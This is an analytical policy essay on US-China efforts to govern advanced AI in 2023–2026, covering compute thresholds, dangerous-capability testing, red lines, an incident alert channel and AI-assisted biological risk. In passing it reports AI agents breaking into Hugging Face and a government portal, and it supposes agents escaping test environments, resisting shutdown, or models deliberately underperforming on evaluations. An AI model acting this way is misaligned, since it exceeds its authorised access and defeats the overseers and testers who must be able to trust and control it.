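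Official Chinese language has also changed. In September 2026 TC260 wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, might exceed "human anticipation and control" (quoted in MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautions that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the piece does not call for slowing down.

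Both sides are partly right because they are talking about different degrees of the same harm. The incidents have made the less severe degrees concrete enough to define, and governments could write a duty to report them now. They are much weaker evidence of how likely an irreversible loss of control is, since people found out and regained control each time. An official who thought extinction far-fetched in 2025 could accept every fact about the Hugging Face attack and still think so, but would find it harder to maintain that AI systems only do what their operators intend.

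### Compute thresholds

Governments might agree on which systems to watch even if they cannot define loss of control exactly. The most popular marker is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word fragment) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

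GCSP sees a rough consensus forming at that figure, citing South Korea's AI law, a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress and the framework from China's TC260. It proposes an international range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. California also uses 10²⁶, but the EU presumes systemic risk from 10²⁵, ten times lower. TC260's framework also looks like doubtful evidence for a consensus. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that the 2025 framework introduced principles for grading risk, but these rank systems by where people use them, how capable they are and how widely they are deployed.

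A compute threshold has practical advantages. A developer knows how much compute a model will need before training starts, and an inspector can estimate it from chips and electricity without seeing the model. Very few companies can afford to exceed the threshold, so the rule doesn't affect other developers.

Training compute is a loose guide to danger. Evo 2, one of the models behind the AI-designed viruses that prompted Lewis's article, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the same rule of thumb, that took around 2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fiftieth of the proposed threshold. For this reason, Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that startled American investors in early 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted it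 while covering the largest American models. Lewis remembers the same pattern in Chinese proposals on conventional arms.

A limit of 10²⁶ operations also does not mark a known point of danger. The students in the threshold experiments met their target because they would lose money if they fell short. A government that exceeds 10²⁶ operations breaks a rule but does not bring on the catastrophe by doing so, so it lacks the selfish motive that made restraint stable in the laboratory. The limit works better as a way to select models for closer examination. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the limit is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, provided every party uses the same figure.

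### Tested capabilities

The closer examination would test for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen or copy itself to another machine. Such tests measure the potential for harm much more directly than counting operations does, and they are already common practice. GCSP cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which, with the consultancy Concordia AI, requires them before release, and the Emirati company G42, which increases its scrutiny as a model's abilities pass set levels.

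A test can only find a dangerous ability once a model has it, and from then on someone could steal the model. A high score proves that an ability exists, but a low one may only mean that the testers failed to draw it out or that the model deliberately underperformed. Two governments could both promise to test for biological uplift and get different results from the same model because one used easier questions. Comparing the questions would help, but a good test of weapons knowledge is also a list of what a weapon maker needs to know. GCSP accepts that some evaluations will stay classified, which leaves each government partly taking the other's word.

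### Red lines and graded responses

Others want governments to prohibit certain outcomes. In September 2025 Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are clear, verifiable and backed by enforcement. As of late November 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

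The call left the choice of lines to governments, though its organisers offered examples, including AI control over nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that replicate themselves. Some of these would be much easier to agree on than others. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI notes. Neither wanted to hand over that decision, and compliance clearly means that a person has to authorise the launch. A ban on mass surveillance would be harder to agree on because it would prohibit something several governments do every day.

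A limit on AI self-improvement is hard to define. In 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. According to jacquesthibs, the Chinese company Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If a manager approves the project and the AI does the rest, it is unclear whether a human has approved each improvement or only the first.

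Even the term "red line" needs defining. In *中美AI博弈*, Li Yan, who directs an institute at CICIR, describes a multilateral framework that would cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines around it. Li counts cutting off a rival's supply chains as unhealthy competition, so a red line in this sense could restrain American export controls as well as dangerous models.

Liu Chong, who heads CICIR's centre for science, technology and strategy, doubts that a single line between safe and unsafe AI can work, because he thinks the technology moves too fast for anyone to fix one. The *South China Morning Post* reported on his article of September 28, 2026, and Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI* relays the newspaper's account. Liu wants the two countries to monitor how risks change and match their response to the level of risk. This requires common terms, so he wants them to agree on how much autonomy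 is dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. Neither country would have to share model parameters or adopt the other's industrial policy.

A simple version might have three levels, since the harm comes in degrees. If an agent broke out of its test environment but stayed inside the company, the company would tell its own regulator. If the agent reached a computer abroad, the regulator would tell the other government within 72 hours. If the developer could not stop it, training of similar models would pause while senior officials talked. Officials could revise one level after an unexpected event without reopening the whole arrangement.

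Graded levels still require drawing lines. The example has three instead of one, and its rule for stopping training is itself a red line. A government might also grade its own incidents leniently. Liu also treats the parties differently, asking American companies in particular to disclose more on the ground that most leading American models are closed.

The request for common terms is easier to support. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since 2019, and each has published three reports on terminology, according to the centre's June 2026 collection of essays. The US and Chinese governments have not agreed on what to call the technology. Washington now prefers "superintelligence", and Beijing says only that it respects the American choice of words.

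Liu and Lewis start from nearly the same premise, that nobody can yet write a lasting threshold for AI. Lewis sees this as a reason to wait, while Liu concludes that the two sides should start with vocabulary. Liu's conclusion follows better, because governments that wait for a lasting threshold before they talk would each have to find it alone, and would learn only afterward whether they had been measuring the same thing.

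## The United States and China on AI, 2023 to 2026

Liu advises starting with vocabulary, but the United States and China agreed first to talk about AI and then to warn each other about incidents. By early December 2026, they had not published a definition of an incident. Their record is still the best available test of the claim that agreement needs a shared understanding and a clear account of the harm, because the two governments met on AI six times in three years while the evidence changed.

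### From Woodside to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping held the first high-level talks on AI in November 2023 in Woodside, California. The Los Angeles Times reported in May 2026 that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI, and that the two leaders had authorised further talks.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. China also complained about American restrictions in its public statement afterwards, so that part of the account is not in doubt. The claim that the delegation dismissed the danger rests mainly on American accounts.

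Americans who worked on the issue disagree about what the Chinese delegation thought. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that China was less preoccupied than the United States with artificial general intelligence, and so found talk of losing control "a bit abstract". He added that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was uninterested in such systems or ignorant of their risks. The newspaper notes that China had won concessions in earlier negotiations by presenting itself as the party that was behind.

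If Sullivan is right, the two governments did not both believe the harm was possible. If Remler is right, they may have, but the Chinese side had a reason not to say so, and the Americans could not be sure that it agreed. More scientific evidence would help if the governments disagreed about whether the harm was possible, but would do little if the Chinese side was unwilling to say it agreed.

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Some accounts describe this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is broader because it also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. A government could let AI search satellite data for missile launches without breaking the agreement, as long as a person decided whether to fire. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat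 algoritmus*, a Czech report, gives the narrower version.

The Lima statement clearly named an act that neither leader wanted, which the Geneva talks had not done, but it had no means of verification. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI, and he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. By his account, the new team was not particularly interested.

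### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Xi raised AI again in October 2025, before the alarms of 2026, when he met Donald Trump in South Korea. He listed it among possible areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). The two leaders also agreed on a trade truce. A month later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they might meet as many as four times in 2026 (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025)).

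In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon that could break into government databases, banks and health systems. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the idea of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

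The two countries may have shared less of this alarm than it seems. Remler said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that leaders of China's top laboratories had complained for months about a shortage of computing power. Some had said they might never catch up. A government may fear a model because of what it could do or because a rival has it, and only the first fear gives both sides a reason to hold back. Attitudes in Washington were also mixed. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank there, said that American policymakers offered almost no support for formal talks with China because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

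Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing but signed nothing on the subject, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). They apparently did agree to the governmental dialogue that Sheehan describes. In July, a Chinese spokesman said Beijing was willing to carry out the "important consensus" the leaders had reached on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*, 2026). Neither account makes clear what the consensus contained.

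The summit's main slogan had a similar weakness. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase that the two governments define differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The council also observed that a new Board of Trade would cover non-sensitive goods but not AI, advanced chips or military technology.

### The agent incidents and the September agreement

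Until July 2026, most of the harms officials feared from advanced AI were hypothetical. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA.

The Australian case mattered most for diplomacy. An American company's software had entered an Australian government system, although Australia had no part in any test and nobody had ordered an attack on it. The same could happen to China. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Governments could worry about this even if they did not believe AI might cause human extinction.

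On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Chip export controls had taken over the Geneva talks, but *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators kept them out of this discussion.

Four days later, Trump said he expected his coming summit with Xi to produce no AI guardrails. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

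The two governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are nearly identical, except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, wherever the Chinese State Council writes "AI". However, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term.

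This is the firmest agreement in the sequence because both governments published the same commitments. But they committed only to talking and to setting up a communication channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would have to report.

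### What the incident channel would have to define

The channel needs a rule for which kinds of events oblige a government to send a warning. In a speech on November 10, Bessent spoke of rapid warnings about serious incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he meant incidents involving the sender's own models. Paul Triolo expects a warning when an agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

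These triggers would give different results for the two incidents of 2026 and for a hypothetical third, in which an American company's AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Australian portal | Chinese hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident with the sender's own models | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Unauthorised access in either country | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |

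All three triggers cover the hospital case. But a trigger based on harm would probably have missed both events that made a channel seem urgent, and it would take effect only after someone had been hurt. Triolo's trigger is easier to apply because it depends only on whether a breach happened, but it would miss agents loose in a third country that might reach China or the United States next.

The severity threshold is harder to settle. If it is low, each government will receive so many minor reports that it stops reading them closely, but if it is high, nobody will use the line until there is a disaster. Damage is also a poor measure in the first hours because nobody has counted it yet. A developer would know sooner whether an agent had crossed a border or resisted a shutdown, which are the markers in the earlier three-level example. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents relies on a similar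 early sign.

Both governments need domestic reporting duties, because neither can pass on a warning it has not received. Triolo told VOA that each would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then the two could agree on a threshold for telling each other. California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The deadline is set by state rather than federal law, and 15 days is far too long for a hotline. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but that rule is aimed at the operators of affected networks, not at developers whose agents break into other people's networks.

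A strict deadline helps only once the developer knows what has happened. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI found only on July 20 that the agents were probably its own. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have known about the attack for days while Washington could truthfully have said it knew of no American involvement. The channel therefore also has to let the victim ask questions, and the other government has to be able to get answers from its companies quickly.

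A crisis channel also needs someone to answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggests assigning technical staff to the AI channel, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks the two leaders should be told quickly about an incident involving nuclear command systems.

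Sending a warning can hurt the sender because it reveals to a rival that a company has lost control of a model, and may also reveal what the model can do or which systems it entered easily. The rival may also doubt that the event was an accident. Logs could support an honest explanation, but an American developer would not want to give them to China, nor a Chinese developer to the United States. Triolo therefore thinks that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

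### Agreements and remarks in Shenzhen

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Washington announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the chip restrictions but called for better coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control.

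The American side described more than this, but only in speech. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The same day Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the military pledge did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

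Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did put other matters in writing, adopting a four-point declaration in Shenzhen on strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. An unwritten promise on AI may still influence what officials do, but neither government can hold the other to specific wording.

Bessent described two different rules, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would cover a naval gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles, but the second probably would not. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

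Both armed forces have reasons to prefer the looser reading. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an enemy does.

"Human control" can therefore mean preventing at least two different harms. Bessent meant preventing a weapon from acting without a commander's decision. The Chinese account was more general and mentioned no limits on military systems, so it could equally mean preventing an AI system from escaping its developer's control.

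Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on the value of AI guardrails, at least at a minimal level. When the interviewer asked what that level meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried by the Romanian outlet Realitatea in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Several news outlets reported that the two had discussed super intelligence without defining it, but Trump was talking about the guardrails when he said this. "Super intelligence" is his name for AI, which he prefers because "artificial" sounds fake to him. A reader who takes the term in the researchers' sense could wrongly conclude that the two presidents negotiated over systems far more capable than people.

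The public positions of the two governments leave little room for strong guardrails. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. Afterwards he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are compatible if he rejects a worldwide regulator but would accept a limited deal with Xi. China wants AI to be governed mainly through the United Nations, though it also accepts the bilateral dialogue.

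Beijing has not endorsed slowing development either. Asked about the American calls to slow down, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China gives equal weight to development and security, and would strengthen safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). This was milder than the outright rejection that Rao reported, but it did not commit China to anything. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that has a strong reason to keep racing, even if he sees the danger clearly.

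By early December, no fuller account of the guardrails or the channel had appeared, and the news had returned to trade. Sky News Arabia reported that Washington had warned American companies about new Chinese regulations and that China's commerce ministry had accused Washington of double standards. Trump and Xi were due to meet in Miami on December 14 and 15.

### Why the two governments moved in 2026

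The incidents are the most direct explanation. When the leaders met in October 2025, Xi only put AI on a list. They met again in May 2026, after Mythos, and agreed to talk but signed nothing. By September, agents had broken into real systems, and the two governments announced a channel designed for that sort of event. The close match between the channel and the incidents suggests that the incidents played a part.

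Three meetings are a small sample, however, and officials may simply have completed in September what they began in May. At Woodside, Xi had also shown interest in an emergency line, long before any break-ins by agents. The incidents probably did more to change minds in Washington, where the administration had previously shown little interest, than in Beijing.

Fear of terrorists and criminals explains less of the cooperation between the two countries. The Straits Times lists hacking of infrastructure and help with biological weapons among their shared concerns, but the September commitments do not mention either specifically. Washington also tends to blame China for misuse. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, and argued that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. In April the White House had accused Chinese actors of copying American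 models on an industrial scale and removing their safeguards. A shared enemy would give the two governments a reason to cooperate, but these American officials describe China as the source of the danger.

The trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027, accounts for much of the timing. It provided the occasion for the summits, and Bessent, who proposed the incident alert, was also handling the trade negotiations. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs to stop American export controls from escalating and sees Trump as Xi's best option for doing so. That would explain why Beijing spoke warmly of cooperation on AI only days after the new chip restrictions, but not why the leaders chose AI incidents over another gesture of goodwill, such as soybean purchases.

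Both leaders also wanted something to announce. KJZZ described a trip with few tangible results, at a time when technology outages at home had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director and voters in both parties had turned against unchecked data centre construction. Promising guardrails answered some of that criticism and required him to give up almost nothing. Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. This seems to contradict Young's argument that governments agree more easily when they do not know who will win. But the leading country can hold talks without giving up its lead, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

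The incidents best explain what the two governments agreed on, while the truce and the wish for results explain when they announced it and why they promised so little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

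On this evidence, governments can sign a general commitment without a clear account of the harm, but they have not yet agreed to specific duties without one. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success is whether the leaders' agreements become working arrangements. For AI, officials would have to spend months defining what counts as an incident and staffing a desk. Their willingness to do this tedious work would be better evidence of a shared fear than another summit announcement.

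## AI-assisted biological attack: where the two risks meet

Many experts think governments could agree more easily on biological attacks planned with AI's help than on any other AI harm, although Washington and Beijing left biological weapons out of their September commitments. They give four reasons. Governments know from pandemics what the outcome would look like. A contagious disease would threaten every state. The feared attacker is often a terrorist group, so no state would have to give up a weapon it wants. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already bans biological weapons, so governments don't need to negotiate over whether they are legitimate.

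### How far each premise holds

COVID-19 gave every government recent experience of a pandemic, so officials can picture another one far more easily than an AI system escaping control. At its peak, the pandemic cost the American economy about $26 billion a day, according to *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. But the US and China still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, and they would probably also dispute the origin of an engineered outbreak.

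The second premise holds for contagious agents but not for all biological weapons. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an attacker could use it in one city without endangering others. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, also warns of AI-designed weapons against crops or livestock, which might ruin the food supply of a single region. The premise therefore supports a fairly narrow agreement. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), the product of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, accordingly cover only outcomes that could have a global impact. ("AIxBio" is the field's shorthand for AI combined with the life sciences.)

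Few biological attacks by people outside government are on record. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in salad bars and made 751 people ill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier sprayed anthrax over part of the city, but it used a harmless vaccine strain. The FBI concluded that the American anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory. If so, the deadliest of these attackers acted alone but had a government's training and materials.

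Governments have different incentives when they fear a terrorist attack than when they are in an arms race. ChinaTalk distinguishes "contingent" cooperation, in which a state that holds back is worse off if its rival cheats, from "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each state takes steps it wants to take anyway and lets the other see them. A government that keeps dangerous material from terrorists gains some safety whatever its rival does. The protection is incomplete because an attacker could buy the material abroad and the disease would cross the border.

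The weakness of the third premise is that states have had by far the largest biological weapons programmes, and some may have them still. AI could make such weapons more attractive to governments. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which more than 40 experts signed in 2025, warns that AI may help an attacker evade disease surveillance and defeat medicines, and that weaker defences could increase the weapons' perceived military value. Goldsmith accepts that states may run their own programmes, and claims only that none of them benefits when open AI models give everyone the same abilities. That claim is easier to defend, but it also means that a government with a secret programme could sincerely support an agreement against bioterrorism, since the agreement would place no obligations on its own scientists.

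The legal ban on biological weapons extends to terrorists. Article IV of the BWC requires national enforcement, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to outlaw the acquisition of biological weapons by non-state groups. Neither text specifies what a government should do about an AI model or an order for DNA. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* points out that negotiators had in mind state programmes that grew pathogens in secure facilities, whereas universities, start-ups and contract laboratories now have strategically important abilities too.

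### What AI adds to an attacker's chances

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, who described two kinds of uplift. General-purpose chatbots may give more people the knowledge to attempt an attack, while specialised biological design tools may let skilled people make something more harmful than they otherwise could. Evidence about one kind of uplift is of little use in assessing the other. The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. One participant noted that research shaping policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and tested models from 2022.

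AI systems now outperform doctoral-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial so far of whether good answers help beginners do laboratory work.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could search the internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory builds a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was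 harmless, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Almost everyone had expected more success and a larger gap between the groups.

| Share completing the central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
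|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on some other measures. In that group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a threefold improvement unlikely. The researchers devised this combined analysis after the main one proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight.

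Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that beginners most needed to see how experienced people handle cells and equipment. Incorrect advice was another obstacle. SecureBio, a nonprofit, and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave such advice, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports. Developers can probably correct bad advice faster than a chatbot can teach manual skill, so newer models might do better in the same trial.

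The trial can't rule out an important effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, tested the steps separately, and included no trained biologists. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

AI companies test their models against danger thresholds they set themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In one of its tests, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans written with only the internet. The Boston trial also included Opus 4. The two studies measured different things,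 but together they suggest that much of the help AI gives with written plans does not carry over to laboratory work.

Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in a June 2026 system card. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The trial did not study well-resourced groups, so its results are compatible with this assessment. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a foreign government has little means of checking the assessment.

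Specialists at a 2025 workshop supported "if-then" rules that tie a measurable sign of danger to a response chosen in advance, according to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*. Governments would need a common measure of uplift to adopt such a rule jointly, but Hong and colleagues note that experts do not yet agree on how much help to a novice is enough to matter.

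### Agreeing on the outcome but not the odds

Governments can disagree widely about how likely an attack is and still agree on some measures against it. Suppose two governments both expect an engineered pandemic to cost $10 trillion. One thinks AI adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of such a pandemic, and the other thinks it adds 1 in 1,000. The added expected loss is then $100 million a year for the first and $10 billion a year for the second.

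Halving this added risk is worth $50 million a year to the sceptical government and $5 billion to the worried one. If screening DNA orders did this for $20 million, both would want it. If restricting open AI models did it for $1 billion, only the worried government would. The two governments can therefore discuss cheap measures without agreeing on the odds, but their disagreement will matter when they discuss expensive ones.

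The real margin may be smaller than in this example. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that every £1 Britain spends on screening averts £3.50 of losses. A government that thought the danger was a quarter as large would expect the same programme to lose money.

### Lewis's objection

In an article for CEPA, James Lewis accepts that AI makes sophisticated biological weapons easier to design. However, he argues that such weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use" because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and he thinks AI changes neither problem. This is one reason he prefers amending existing agreements to negotiating a new one.

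The Boston trial casts doubt on the claim that these weapons are easy to make, since most beginners given the materials could not produce even a harmless virus. That makes an attack by amateurs less likely, which supports his conclusion. His point about use is strongest for agents that an attacker has to spread over a wide area. But a contagious agent spreads from person to person, and the risk of infection deters only attackers who care about their own survival or population. Governments usually care about both, but an apocalyptic sect may not. The signatories of NTI's statement also think AI could help design pathogens that spread more easily than natural ones, possibly within a few years, though they call the timing uncertain.

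Amending the BWC would be slow. An amendment takes effect only after a majority of the parties accept it, and then binds only those that have accepted it. The parties have struggled for years to agree on much smaller steps. Lewis's advice is more practical if it means using existing law better. A government could require companies to screen DNA orders as part of its duties under Article IV and Resolution 1540, without waiting for a new treaty or an amendment.

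### Unofficial talks

Most international cooperation on the risk of AI-assisted biological attack has been between experts, not governments. NTI runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which brings together scientists, companies and policy specialists. Teran, a consultant to NTI, describes two working groups that met in the autumn of 2024, one on safeguards for biological design tools and the other on assessing risks. The forum also helped develop the 2025 statement. Its signatories, who signed as individuals, include Yoshua Bengio, employees of Anthropic and the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, and the Chinese scientists Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Weiwen Zhang.

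St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have endorsed INHR's recommendations, but these institutions cannot commit their governments either.

The most direct American-Chinese effort is a series of talks between NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which is formally non-governmental. Diplomats call such meetings "Track II" because the participants do not negotiate for their governments. After an exchange in 2024 and online talks in January 2025, the group met in Beijing that November. In February 2026 the two organisations published a *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, which reported "significant agreement on the nature of the biosecurity risks facing both countries". The statement calls for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, joint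 assessment of emerging risks, and rules against mirror life.

This is good evidence that informed people in both countries can describe the harm the same way, but weaker evidence about their governments. The text calls for screening "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so each country could decide how strict to be. It also identifies non-state actors as the threat and does not mention state weapons programmes, which probably made it easier to sign.

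Some governments have made commitments to each other, mostly among allies and on biosecurity in general. The UK government's *Joint Statement US-UK Strategic Dialogue on Biological Security*, from January 2024, covers disease surveillance and methods for tracing an attack to its source. Commercial policy between the United States and China is becoming more restrictive. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the US Treasury proposed in October to bar certain American investments in Chinese biotechnology, and that a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" was due by December 18.

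### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI-designed pathogen is only data until someone makes its genetic material, and most laboratories order that material from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

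Screening of synthetic DNA orders began after scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Companies then set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders and now include the Chinese firms BGI and GenScript. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" because a supplier that skips the checks may win the order.

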